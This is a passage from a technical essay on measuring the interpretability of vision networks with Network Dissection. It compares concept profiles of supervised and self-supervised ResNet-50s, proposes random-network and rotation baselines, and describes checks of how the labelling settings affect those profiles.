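Mustapha and colleagues found that unique-concept counts varied little across most of their models. MoCo-v2 and SeLa-v2 had the most unique concepts, while InsDis, PCL-v1 and SeLa-v1 had the fewest, apart from the two SimCLR models with their very small profiles. Unit counts varied more:

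| Model | Unique concepts | Labelled units | Units per concept | Share of the 2,048 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | about 90 | over 800 | about 9 or more | over 39% |
| BYOL | about 90 | under 700 | under 8 | under 34% |
| DeepCluster-v2 | about 90 | under 700 | under 8 | under 34% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. The supervised network covered no more concepts than the other two, but had over 100 more units detecting them. This doesn't mean that supervision always leads to more repetition. Mustapha and colleagues report that MoCo-v2 and InfoMin had the largest unit counts among the self-supervised methods, and Dai and colleagues had already found more labelled units in MoCo-v2 than in a supervised network.

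Models that detect equal numbers of concepts don't necessarily detect the same ones. If two models each detect 90 of the same 144 concepts, they could have anywhere from 36 (90 + 90 − 144) to 90 in common. Mustapha and colleagues write that most models have similar unique concepts, which comes close to saying that the models learned the same concepts and differ only in how often they repeat them, but equal counts alone can't establish that. The concept profiles show the overlap because they record which concepts each model detected.

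A comparison of two vision transformers found a similar pattern with a different measure. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests how well the sign of a single number in a model's output, positive or negative, separates one group of ImageNet classes from other images. It reports how many of these numbers score above 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Group | DINOv2 | Supervised transformer |
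|---|---|---|
| Primates | 30 | 107 |
| Cats | 26 | 48 |
| Fish | 10 | 39 |
| Birds | 1 | 8 |
| Vehicles | 0 | 3 |

DINOv2, which is self-supervised, had at least one such number for 9 of the 12 groups, but the supervised model had more of them for each group in the table. Coverage was again fairly similar, with more repetition under supervision. The test favours the supervised model, though, because the groups consist of classes it had learned to tell apart. The models' training data probably differed as well, since Dorszewski and colleagues report that DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabelled images, far more than ImageNet contains.

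### Which early conclusions have changed

Self-supervised networks can now match supervised ones in interpretability, at least among networks trained on ImageNet. BYOL and DeepCluster-v2 detect as many unique concepts as the supervised ResNet-50, and MoCo-v2 has more labelled units. But the strongest network in 2017 had learned from scenes, and neither Dai and colleagues nor Mustapha and colleagues included one like it. The improvement is probably due to newer training methods, although the switch from AlexNet to ResNet-50 may also have helped.

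Contrastive models clearly have many units for objects and their parts, so the old picture of networks that detect textures and little else is out of date. It is harder to say whether texture detectors still dominate, because Dissect has no texture category. A unit for stripes or dots would have to go under another label or remain unlabelled, so the 2022 profiles could hide many texture units.

Zhou and colleagues' case for preferring the unique-concept count also looks weaker now. That preference made sense when networks differed greatly in how many concepts they covered, but the newer ResNet-50 models differ mostly in how many units detect concepts, and the meaning of that count is less certain.

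Finally, a larger profile is not, on its own, evidence of a better model. Bau and colleagues found that networks with more unique object detectors tended to classify better, but there were exceptions. On some object datasets, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet did best, although the same architecture trained on scenes had more object detectors. The SimCLR models are a more extreme exception, with good accuracy and hardly any labelled units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, an analysis of more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, reports that units tend to be less interpretable in models that classify better. It scores how easy each unit is to understand and doesn't count concepts, so both this result and Bau and colleagues' could be right.

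## Setting baselines with random and rotated networks

A concept profile is hard to interpret unless we know what the same method finds in an untrained network. Mustapha and colleagues therefore ran Dissect on a ResNet-50 with random weights. Some of its units passed the IoU threshold of 0.04, but only for a handful of concepts such as sky, floor and person. The images that most activated these units had nothing recognisable in common. They concluded that the active regions happened to overlap with things that appear often in the photographs, and they call this a major weakness of Dissect.

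The two SimCLR models had even fewer labels than the untrained network, and their labels were for similar concepts. Yet SimCLR-v2 does well on ImageNet, so the number of labels isn't simply a measure of how much a network has learned. Mustapha and colleagues suggest that SimCLR encodes information differently from the other models, but they don't say how.

### What pure chance gives

Suppose a unit's mask covers a share *q* of all pixels and a concept covers a share *p*, and that the two are independent. They then have a share *pq* of the pixels in common, and together they cover *p* + *q* − *pq*. Over a large dataset, the IoU should therefore be close to

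*pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

Dissect's masks cover 1% of the pixels (*q* = 0.01). For a concept that covers 20% (*p* = 0.2), the IoU expected by chance is 0.002 / 0.208 = 0.0096. This value can't exceed *q* however common the concept is, because *p* + *q* − *pq* is never smaller than *p*. The chance IoU is therefore at most 0.01 in Dissect, a quarter of the threshold, and at most 0.005 in the 2017 version, where masks cover 0.5% of the pixels.

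*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold of 0.04 as surprisingly low. The threshold is low if we expect a car detector to outline cars, but well above what independent masks would reach.

Chance could still produce some labels, since 2,048 units and 1,825 concepts make about 3.7 million pairs, but it is unlikely to do so for common concepts. With 1,000 photographs, a ResNet-50 unit has 49,000 activations, of which 490 make up its mask. If sky covers 20% of the pixels, about 98 of the 490 should fall on sky by chance, give or take 9. An IoU of 0.04 would require 396. Neighbouring positions in a photograph aren't independent, so the true spread is wider than 9, but probably not wide enough to reach 396.

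Chance matches are more likely for rare concepts. If only one photograph contains a concept, a unit that happens to be most active on that photograph could get the label. This is a reason to use many images, but chance matches of this kind can't explain labels for common concepts such as sky and floor.

We can also calculate how strongly a unit has to favour a concept to get its label. A mask placed at random has a share *p* of its area on the concept. To reach the threshold, it needs (1/*p* + 1/*q*) / 26 times as much. For Dissect's masks, this gives:

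| Share of pixels the concept covers | IoU expected by chance | Share of the mask needed for the label | Multiple of the chance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0009 | 4% | 42 |
| 2% | 0.0067 | 12% | 5.8 |
| 10% | 0.0092 | 42% | 4.2 |
| 20% | 0.0096 | 81% | 4.0 |

To be labelled with a very common concept, a unit needs to favour it only about four times more than chance, but for a rare concept the figure is 42 times. (A concept that covers more than 25% of pixels can't be a label, because the mask's size is fixed.) A weak preference for some simple visual property is therefore much more likely to get a unit labelled "sky" than "kettle". This would explain why the untrained network's few labels were for frequent concepts, but not where the preference comes from.

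### What an untrained network responds to

A unit with random weights still computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its output depends on the image's brightness, colour and texture. Skies are usually bright, smooth and at the top of the photograph. A unit could respond strongly to them for any of these reasons without having learned anything about skies.

The best evidence on texture comes from *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (Cao and Wu, 2021). Cao and Wu added up all the activation maps in the last layer of an untrained ResNet-50 and drew a box around the positions with above-average totals. They counted the box as correct if its IoU with the true box around the object was at least 50%. On ImageNet, the untrained network was correct for 48.2% of images and a supervised one for 51.9%, while a box around the whole image was correct for 38.8%. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the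 untrained network was correct for 41.8%, the supervised one for 44.8% and the whole-image box for 19.1%.

Cao and Wu suspect that this happens because backgrounds have less texture than objects. Many of the network's layers apply ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, and Cao and Wu think it is more likely to zero out smooth regions. In support of this, the untrained network's accuracy on birds fell to 22.6% when they replaced ReLU with a sigmoid function, and it also fell when they removed layers.

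This could explain the label "person", since people tend to be more textured than the walls or lawns behind them. It doesn't explain "sky" as easily, because smooth regions should have low totals. But a few of the 2,048 units could still be more active in smooth regions, even if the total is lower there. A unit with mostly negative weights could be most active where its inputs are low.

Position is another possible source. Convolutional networks usually surround each map with zeros (zero padding) so that filters can be applied at the edges. As *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* (2020) explains, some of a filter's weights are then multiplied by zero near the border, so the filter's expected output depends on its position. This should also happen with random weights. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, 24 of the 49 positions are on the border.

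Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, trained a small network to predict horizontal position from the features of a frozen, pretrained one. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.01 with the true positions when it used only the image, and 0.93 when it used features from a ResNet-152. With those features, the correlation was 0.99 even on completely white images. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, found that networks without padding don't encode position.

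But these results are for trained networks, and *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) reports that the patterns created by padding are significantly weaker before training. Position alone would probably not be enough anyway. Suppose sky fills the top 30% of a third of the photographs, and so covers 10% of all pixels. A unit that responded only to position would be active in the same place in every photograph, so at most a third of its mask could lie on sky, which is less than the 42% required in the table. A unit that also preferred bright regions could reach 42%.

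Researchers could test which of these properties matters most, since Network Dissection isn't limited to a network's own units. They could treat the image's brightness, smoothness, or height in the frame as a unit and see which labels each gets. If brightness alone got the label "sky", a sky unit in a trained network would need a much higher IoU than brightness to be interesting.

### Rotating the units

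Testing an untrained network shows which labels a unit can get without learning. We need a different test to tell whether a low count of detected concepts means that a trained network has learned few of them. Zhou and colleagues ran one by mixing a network's units in a way that preserves all their information.

Suppose a layer has only two units. The first has the value 10 on cars and 0 on grass, and the second has 0 on cars and 10 on grass. We can replace them with two new units, their sum and the second minus the first, each divided by √2. The new units have the values 7.1 and −7.1 on cars, and both have the value 7.1 on grass. The first new unit doesn't distinguish cars from grass, but no information is lost, because subtracting the second new unit from the first and dividing by √2 gives back the old car unit.

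In a layer with 256 units, a random rotation makes each new unit a mixture of all 256 old ones, with a typical weight of 1/16 for each. Distances between images' activations stay the same, and the next layer can undo the rotation exactly. The new units should match about as many concepts as the old ones if interpretable concepts can be found in any direction, and fewer if learning has aligned concepts with individual units.

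When Zhou and colleagues rotated the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, its units detected 80% fewer unique concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The researchers also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of unique concepts fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which had more before rotation.

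To check whether the network could still classify accurately, they froze an AlexNet up to this layer and retrained the layers above it from scratch, with and without a random rotation in between. The original accuracy was 50.3%. After retraining, it was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. So a network can lose most of its concept detectors and still classify almost as accurately.

The test also shows why looking at a few top images isn't enough. One rotated unit seemed to be a convincing head detector in the images that activated it most, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the original unit's.

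### A possible explanation for SimCLR

SimCLR might resemble a rotated network. It could represent cars, fur and sky along directions that don't line up with its units. Dissect would then find few labels, but a linear classifier would still do well because it can combine units freely. This is only a hypothesis, and it has some problems.

It doesn't explain why SimCLR differs from MoCo-v2, which is also contrastive but has one of the largest unit counts. Both methods compare outputs using measures that don't change under rotation, so neither has an obvious way to align concepts with units. ReLU might align them, since it prevents negative outputs from individual units but not from mixtures of units. But both networks use ReLU, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

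Both SimCLR models may also have had labels similar to the random network's because of an error in the code. If the code loaded the SimCLR weights incorrectly, or scaled the images differently from those used in training, the network could behave much like an untrained one. The accuracy figures don't rule this out, because Ericsson and colleagues obtained them separately. Reproducing the known ImageNet accuracy with the same code and images used for Dissect would rule out both errors.

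To test the rotation hypothesis, researchers could look for combinations of SimCLR's units that match concepts better than single units do. They should fit the combinations on one set of images and score them on another, since a weighted sum of 2,048 units can fit almost anything. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* provides another test, because its clusters depend only on distances between images, which a rotation doesn't change. If SimCLR scored close to MoCo-v2 on that test, it would be hard to argue that SimCLR had learned fewer concepts.

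### Repeat runs and batch normalisation

Training the same network twice gives two different sets of weights, so some differences between profiles will be noise. In Zhou and colleagues' three repeat runs of AlexNet, the counts stayed similar and accuracy stayed at about 50.0%.

This is reassuring for totals, but a model's position on a map depends on its counts for individual concepts, which could vary more. One run might have twelve car units and five bus units, and the next might have the reverse. The networks were also supervised, so the result may not apply to self-supervised models. For most self-supervised models, the 2022 comparison used a single downloaded copy, so a small difference between two of them might disappear if someone retrained both.

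Zhou and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added batch normalisation to every convolutional layer. Accuracy rose slightly, to 50.5%, but the number of concept detectors fell significantly. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, with an effect similar to that of their random rotations. They did not test this explanation directly.

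Batch normalisation can't be the only factor, because ResNets use it throughout, yet a ResNet had the most unique concepts of the five architectures that Zhou and colleagues compared. It also can't explain the SimCLR result by itself, because every model on the 2022 map is a ResNet-50. But its effect shows that a baseline from one architecture may not be valid for another.

### Random language models

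Research on language models has found a similar problem using a different method. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. Another language model then wrote an explanation of what each feature responds to, and the researchers tested whether that model could use the explanation to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones.

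In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. A control that replaced every word with fresh noise each time it appeared scored near chance, so the method didn't give everything a high score. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer language models and on models of chess games had found clear differences.

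The random and trained models' features differed more than their scores did. In the random models, features were usually active on only one or a few words, even in later layers, whereas in the trained models they responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A feature for a single word is easy to explain, so it gets a good score even though the network has done little more than pass the word along. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

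*SAEBench* (2025) supports this reading. On a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the automatic scores were only slightly higher for the trained version than for the random one. Most tests that used labelled data separated the two clearly, and a probe on the model's activations was 94% accurate for the trained version and 84% for the random one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders on vision models may therefore need two baselines, one with a random network and one with a partly random autoencoder.

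The result only partly carries over to Network Dissection. The method labelled units with a handful of concepts in an untrained ResNet-50 and about 90 in the supervised one, so the unique-concept count does separate them. We should expect this because the same word always enters a language model as the same token, whereas two images of dogs can have hardly any pixel values in common. A random language model can pass on a word, but a random vision model would have to group very different images together to detect dogs. The nearest equivalent of a single-word feature in vision is probably a unit that detects a colour or a bright, smooth region.

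There is some evidence for this difference. Cao and Wu trained a linear classifier on an untrained ResNet-50, and it was 0.5% accurate on 200 image classes, the same as guessing. The test may not be very sensitive, because a MoCo-v2 network trained briefly on 10,000 images also scored 0.5%. Still, the untrained network located objects well, though it was apparently useless for identifying them.

### A procedure for baselines

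A single random network gives no idea of how much random networks differ, and a fixed threshold treats sky and kettles alike. The following procedure deals with both problems:

1. **Measure several untrained networks.** Use the same architecture, images and vocabulary as for the trained models, and start from at least ten sets of random weights. The way of drawing the weights matters too. In Cao and Wu's test on ImageNet, a scheme unsuited to ReLU lowered the untrained ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.2% to 42.2%. Heap and colleagues also drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and these networks resembled the trained models more closely than networks at the start of training did. It is worth including both kinds.
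2. **Set a threshold for each concept.** Find the highest IoU that any unit in these networks reaches for the concept. Use this value if it is above 0.04, and 0.04 otherwise. Each unit in a trained model then gets the highest-scoring label among the concepts whose thresholds it passes. With ten networks, there is about a 1 in 11 chance that another untrained network would beat the best of them for a given concept.
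3. **Count the labels in new untrained networks.** The networks that set the thresholds can't provide the baseline counts, since none of their units pass. A further five would do.
4. **Rotate each trained model.** Apply several random rotations to its activations, recalculate every unit's activation cut-off, and label the new units in the same way.
5. **Report the excess.** For each concept, subtract the average count in the new untrained networks from the count in the trained model, and give the range. Keep negative values, because they are what would reveal another case like SimCLR.

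Here is an invented example for one trained model:

| | "sky" | "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Units above 0.04 in the trained model | 40 | 12 |
| Average above 0.04 in untrained networks | 30 | 0 |
| Highest IoU in the first ten untrained networks | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| New threshold | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Units above the new threshold in the trained model | 6 | 12 |
| Average in five new untrained networks | 0.2 | 0 |
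| Excess | 5.8 | 12 |

The ordinary profile has more than three times as many sky units as car units, but after the correction it has about twice as many car units as sky units. Common concepts have the largest counts in untrained networks, so the correction should change their counts most.

The counts from the rotated copies should be reported next to the profile, not subtracted from it, because they measure how much the labels depend on the choice of units. If a model has 700 labelled units and its rotated copies have about 100, the labels depend on the particular units that training produced. If the copies have nearly as many labels as the original, its units are no easier to name than arbitrary directions, and a small profile is little evidence of what the model has learned. The rotation hypothesis predicts this second result for SimCLR, but SimCLR has so few labels to begin with that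 a search for better directions would be more informative.

These baselines don't require training a new vision model. At the speed Dai and colleagues reported, labelling fifteen untrained networks would take less than a day on one graphics card, and the same fifteen could serve as a baseline for every model with that architecture. The rotated copies add work for each model, but they can reuse the activations already computed for the original labelling.

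## Checking how far the profile depends on the labelling method

Dissect has several settings, and two people who choose them differently can get different profiles for the same network. A difference between two models is worth interpreting only if it persists under reasonable changes to these settings.

### The IoU threshold

Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of their networks stayed stable at other IoU thresholds. In *Inter-model Interpretability*, Mustapha and colleagues also tried other thresholds, but higher ones left very few units with a label, and lower ones labelled many units that were only sparsely active on the concept. They kept 0.04 as a compromise.

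Both remarks can be true, since one is about the order of the networks and the other about the number and quality of the labels. But Zhou and colleagues compared networks as different as AlexNet and ResNet-152, whose order should be hard to change. The 2022 models share an architecture, and most have similar numbers of unique concepts, so their order may be easier to change. Mustapha and colleagues don't report whether the order of these models changed at other thresholds, and neither group reports the order within each category.

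It is easy to construct a case in which the order does change. Here are the highest IoUs for the units of two invented models, leaving out units below 0.04:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Units whose best match is an object | 0.041, 0.043, 0.044, 0.046 | 0.052, 0.080, 0.110 |
| Units whose best match is a material | 0.062, 0.070, 0.090 | 0.060, 0.150 |
| Labelled units at a threshold of 0.04 | 7 (4 objects, 3 materials) | 5 (3 objects, 2 materials) |
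| Labelled units at a threshold of 0.05 | 3 (0 objects, 3 materials) | 5 (3 objects, 2 materials) |

Model A has more labelled units at a threshold of 0.04 but fewer at 0.05. The reversal comes entirely from the object detectors, because all of A's score just above 0.04. A has more material detectors at both thresholds.

The threshold also affects some categories more than others. For a threshold *t*, the overlap between a mask of area *M* and a concept of area *C* has to exceed *t*(*M* + *C*) / (1 + *t*). With Dissect's masks, which cover 1% of the pixels, this share of the mask has to lie on the concept:

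| Share of all pixels the concept covers | Threshold 0.02 | Threshold 0.04 | Threshold 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| 2% | 6% | 12% | 22% |
| 9.1% (the average colour) | 20% | 39% | 75% |
| 12.5% | 26% | 52% | 100% |

If the IoU threshold were doubled to 0.08, a unit for a small object could still meet it fairly easily, but a unit for an average colour would need three quarters of its mask on that colour, so colour detectors would probably disappear first. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would presumably give untrained networks many more labels too, because 0.02 is only twice the highest IoU we would expect from independent masks.

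### The activation cut

The activation cut determines how much of a unit's weaker activity counts. For the most interpretable units of two ResNets, *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% by activation. The labels mostly fitted the top 0.1%, but many images in the larger groups were only slightly related to the label. Colour labels fitted these groups better than labels for more complex concepts did, partly because the dataset contained few images of each complex concept.

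These percentages refer to whole images, whereas Dissect's refer to positions, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a looser cut helps colours, both because more of a colour unit's mask stays on its colour and because a smaller share of the mask has to be there.

This is also a reason not to compare unit counts across studies. Dai and colleagues used the 2017 version of the method, with its six categories, and the 2022 study used Dissect. If MoCo-v2 had more labelled units in one study than in the other, the difference could come from the cutoff or the vocabulary.

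### The vocabulary and the images

Mustapha and colleagues found units that respond to pianos, but no unit got the label "piano". They attribute this to Dissect's incomplete range of concepts. In the profile, a unit that responds to pianos therefore looks the same as one that responds to nothing recognisable.

The segmentation network may instead have failed to mark the pianos, or the pianos may have covered too few pixels for any unit to reach the threshold. It would be easy to find out which explanation is right by checking whether "piano" is in the vocabulary and counting the pixels with that label.

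Changing the vocabulary can also move units between categories. Most of Dissect's parts are box halves, such as the top half of a dog. If we removed them, many of the units with those labels would probably get the label for the whole object instead. A model that seemed to specialise in parts might then seem to specialise in objects.

The choice of images matters because the size of the mask is fixed. The 2022 study used scene photographs from Places, but all its trained models had learned from ImageNet, which includes 118 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes. If the scenes contain few dogs, most of a dog unit's mask must cover other things. The profiles may therefore undercount animal detectors, especially in models that have many.

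Oikarinen and Weng measured how much their labelling method depends on the images it uses. They applied it to the 1,000 output units of an ImageNet ResNet-50, where each unit's correct label is the name of its class, and had it choose among those names. It chose correctly for 95.0% of the units with ImageNet photographs, 70.5% with Broden and 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs from 100 classes. Unsuitable images could reduce Dissect's accuracy even more, because a concept that never appears in them always has an IoU of zero.

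### Errors of the segmentation network

Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels, chairs cover 20,000, and 1,500 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 1,500 / 28,500 = 0.053, so the unit counts as a chair detector. Now suppose the segmentation network misses half of the chair pixels at random. The chair area falls to 10,000 and the overlap to 750. The IoU becomes 750 / 19,250 = 0.039, so the unit loses its label although its mask is the same.

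Using the same segmentation network for every model doesn't cancel out all of these errors. If the errors lower the scores of chair units, a model with many chair units just above the threshold would lose more of them than a model with a few that score well above it. Errors that depend on appearance are harder to predict. If the segmentation network confuses wood with leather, models whose units confuse them too will score too high.

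The 2022 study doesn't measure how these errors affect its profiles. One way to measure this is to label the same units twice on human-annotated images, first using the annotations and then using the segmentation network's output. The images should be ones the network wasn't trained on, or its errors will look too small.

### The layer

In Zhou and colleagues' human evaluation of AlexNet, 36 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer responded to colours and only 2 to objects. In the fifth layer, objects were by far the largest category. A category profile can therefore depend as much on the layer as on the model.

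Even when every model is a ResNet-50, the last layer may not play the same role in each. According to Mustapha and colleagues, adding projection heads was one of the main changes from the v1 to the v2 models. These are extra layers between the ResNet and the training task, and researchers normally discard them after training. Adding them puts the last ResNet layer further from the training task. If MoCo-v1 and MoCo-v2 have different profiles, they may have learned different concepts, or the same concepts in different layers. Profiling an earlier layer as well would help to distinguish these two explanations.

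### One label per unit

Each unit gets only one label, so counting it in one category excludes it from the others. A unit that is active on dogs might have an IoU of 0.10 with "fur" and 0.09 with "dog". It would count as a material detector, but with a slightly different set of photographs it could count as an object detector.

Zhou and colleagues saw labels switch like this when they retrained an ImageNet network on scenes. One unit that had detected white dogs was labelled "white" (a colour), then "crystalline" (a texture), and finally "waterfall". The unit's behaviour was also changing, but probably less abruptly than the category of its label.

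We could instead count every concept above the threshold, which would address Dai and colleagues' worry that the unique-concept count misses some. But many concepts overlap, so a single dog unit might count for "dog", "fur", "brown" and the top half of a dog. A compromise is to keep the best label within each category, so that each unit could have up to four labels and "fur" would no longer replace "dog".

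### Labelling units with text

A more radical check replaces the masks altogether. CLIP-Dissect does this with CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors. Training on images paired with text made the vectors of matching images and text similar, so CLIP can estimate how well any word fits any image without anyone marking pixels.

The method has three steps:

1. Compute how well each word in a list fits each image in a collection, using CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng mostly use the 20,000 most common English words.
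2. Run the same images through the network being studied, and average each unit's activation map to get one number per image.
3. Give the unit the word whose fit across the images is most similar to the unit's activations.

The best of their similarity measures, SoftWPMI, uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. It favours words that fit those images well, and subtracts a term for how well each word fits the top images of the layer's units in general, which keeps a vague word from scoring highest for every unit. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of measure. In the ImageNet test above, SoftWPMI was 95.0% accurate, while the simpler cosine similarity was 15.9% accurate.

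Unlike a Dissect profile, a CLIP-Dissect profile would probably include a piano unit, because the vocabulary is much larger and a piano doesn't have to fill a certain number of pixels. CLIP-Dissect can also name things that are missing from the images. With CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs, it found the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog units in the output layer.

CLIP-Dissect would also label more units. It gives every unit a word, so counting labelled units requires a minimum similarity between unit and word. Oikarinen and Weng chose a threshold at which human evaluators gave the descriptions an average score of 0.75 out of 1, and 77.8% of the units in an ImageNet ResNet-50 passed. Dissect labels over 39% of the last-layer units in the supervised ResNet-50. These figures don't cover the same layers, but much of the gap probably comes from the labelling method.

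We should also expect CLIP-Dissect to label fewer units as colours or materials and more as objects or scenes. Averaging the activation map discards the location of the activity, and photographs of dogs nearly always contain fur, so a unit that detects fur is hard to distinguish from one that detects dogs. CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to an early unit that was probably detecting stripes, and "underwater" to another that was probably detecting blue. It missed a unit that responded to white backgrounds. Someone would also have to sort the 20,000 words into categories before computing a profile.

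It is unclear whether CLIP-Dissect is more accurate than Network Dissection for this purpose. On the output units of a scene classifier, it found the exact class name for 58% of the 267 classes that Broden covers, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. But this test suits CLIP-Dissect, which ignores location, because a scene class describes the whole image. For ordinary units, crowdworkers rated CLIP-Dissect's labels 3.57 out of 5 on average, only about one point above the 2.61 they gave randomly chosen words.

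Two other labelling methods would change the counts in different ways. Compositional Explanations combines Broden's concepts with logical operators, so a unit that is active on both horses and dogs can be labelled "horse or dog". MILAN trains a model to describe in words the images that most activate a unit. Its descriptions can be too general, such as "vehicles" for a unit that detects buses. Counting unique concepts would also require deciding which phrases mean the same thing.

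### How good a score IoU is

These methods also differ in how they score a match. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng compare 18 scores in a common framework. They represent a unit as a list of its activations on a set of inputs, and a concept as a list showing which of those inputs contain it. An input can be an image, a pixel or a word. Every score is a formula that compares the two lists. The remaining choices are the formula, the source of the concept labels, the size of the inputs and the dataset.

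Their example is a unit that responds to pets. The inputs are six photographs, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the first three. Recall is the share of active inputs that contain the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept on which the unit is active:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
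| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that detects pets, only IoU singles out "pet" as the right label. Recall is the same for "pet" as for "animal", which is too general, and precision is the same for "pet" as for "dog" or "cat", which are too specific.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng proposed two sanity checks for scores that measure how well a concept matches a unit. The missing labels test deletes a random half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too specific. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too general. A good score should fall in both tests. They counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001 for units from vision and language models, then repeated the tests on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in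 every test.

They also checked whether each score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for units with a known function, such as a classifier's output units. On this measure, 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0. Here are some of the results for real units:

| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Ranking of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
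| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.80 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). F1 always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Cosine similarity passed, but adding the same constant to all activations made its ranking of labels almost useless.

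Most failures come from rare concepts. If a concept appears in one input out of a thousand, deleting half its labels lowers the accuracy of a perfect unit by only 0.0005, because the unit and the labels still agree on nearly all inputs. The IoU, however, falls from 1 to 0.5 no matter how rare the concept is.

Two of the results affect evidence we have already used. Bau and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a label fit a unit's most active images. This effectively measures recall, so the workers could have accepted some labels that were too general. SoftWPMI extends WPMI, which passes with some settings and fails with others, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng call WPMI's result inconclusive.

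IoU performs well, but it ranks correct labels less reliably than correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC do. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng think this is because IoU reduces activations to "active" or "inactive", and no single threshold suits every unit. They used the threshold that worked best on a small sample of units, whereas Dissect always uses 1%.

The pet unit's label depends on the cut, even when the scoring measure stays the same. If a tighter cut keeps only the two dogs, the IoU is 1 for "dog" and 0.67 for "pet", so the label becomes "dog". If a looser cut adds the bear and the monkey, the label becomes "animal", with an IoU of 0.83 against 0.6 for "pet". The sanity checks also don't test the threshold of 0.04, so passing them doesn't justify it.

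### A procedure for checking the settings

To find out whether a comparison between models depends on the settings, we can recompute the profiles under a small grid of them:

1. **Choose the alternatives.** A reasonable grid has three IoU thresholds (0.03, 0.04 and 0.06), three cuts (0.5%, 1% and 2%), two vocabularies (with and without box halves), two image sets (Places and ImageNet) and two label rules (one label per unit or one per category). That makes 72 combinations.
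2. **Save the IoU of every unit with every concept.** Only the cut and the images change these values, so each model needs six tables. At the speed Dai and colleagues reported, 14 models would take about five days on one graphics card. The other settings only require counting again.
3. **Repeat the baselines.** Looser settings give untrained networks more labels as well, so each combination needs its own baseline counts.
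4. **Rank the models within each category.** Do this separately for unit counts and unique-concept counts.
5. **Compare each ranking with the one from the standard settings.** Kendall's tau is a suitable measure. It is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so if 8 of them reverse, tau is (83 − 8) / 91 = 0.82.
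6. **Report the median and the lowest tau for each category.** Say which setting produced the lowest, and give the range of each model's counts.

The ranges help show whether a low tau matters. If several models each detect about 90 unique concepts, gaining or losing two can reorder them without any important change. A low tau is more serious when the counts are far apart, as they are for objects in the invented example above.

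The layer and the segmentation network need to be varied in separate runs, because testing every combination would take too many runs. CLIP-Dissect would be a useful final check on the object labels, but it ignores location, so a disagreement about colours or materials would be hard to interpret. If the models' ranking is stable for objects but keeps changing for colours, it would be better to compare the models by objects and leave out colours.

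## Projecting many models into one space with principal components

Each concept profile in the 2022 study is a list of 144 unit counts, and 15 such lists are hard to compare by eye. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the 144 counts with two or three coordinates that preserve as much of the difference between models as possible, so we can plot each model as a point. *Inter-model Interpretability* calls this plot the Learned Concepts Embedding (LCE). A model's position in the plot depends heavily on how the counts were scaled before PCA.

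### The matrix

Mustapha and colleagues put the counts in a matrix with one row per model and one column per concept. They then divided each count by the number of concepts in its category, so the entry for model *m* and concept *c* is

*D*(*m*, *c*) / *t*<sub>*c*</sub>

where *t*<sub>*c*</sub> is 67 for an object, 54 for a part, 16 for a material and 8 for a colour. A model with 12 units for "car" and 12 for "fur" would have the entries 12 / 67 = 0.18 and 12 / 16 = 0.75.

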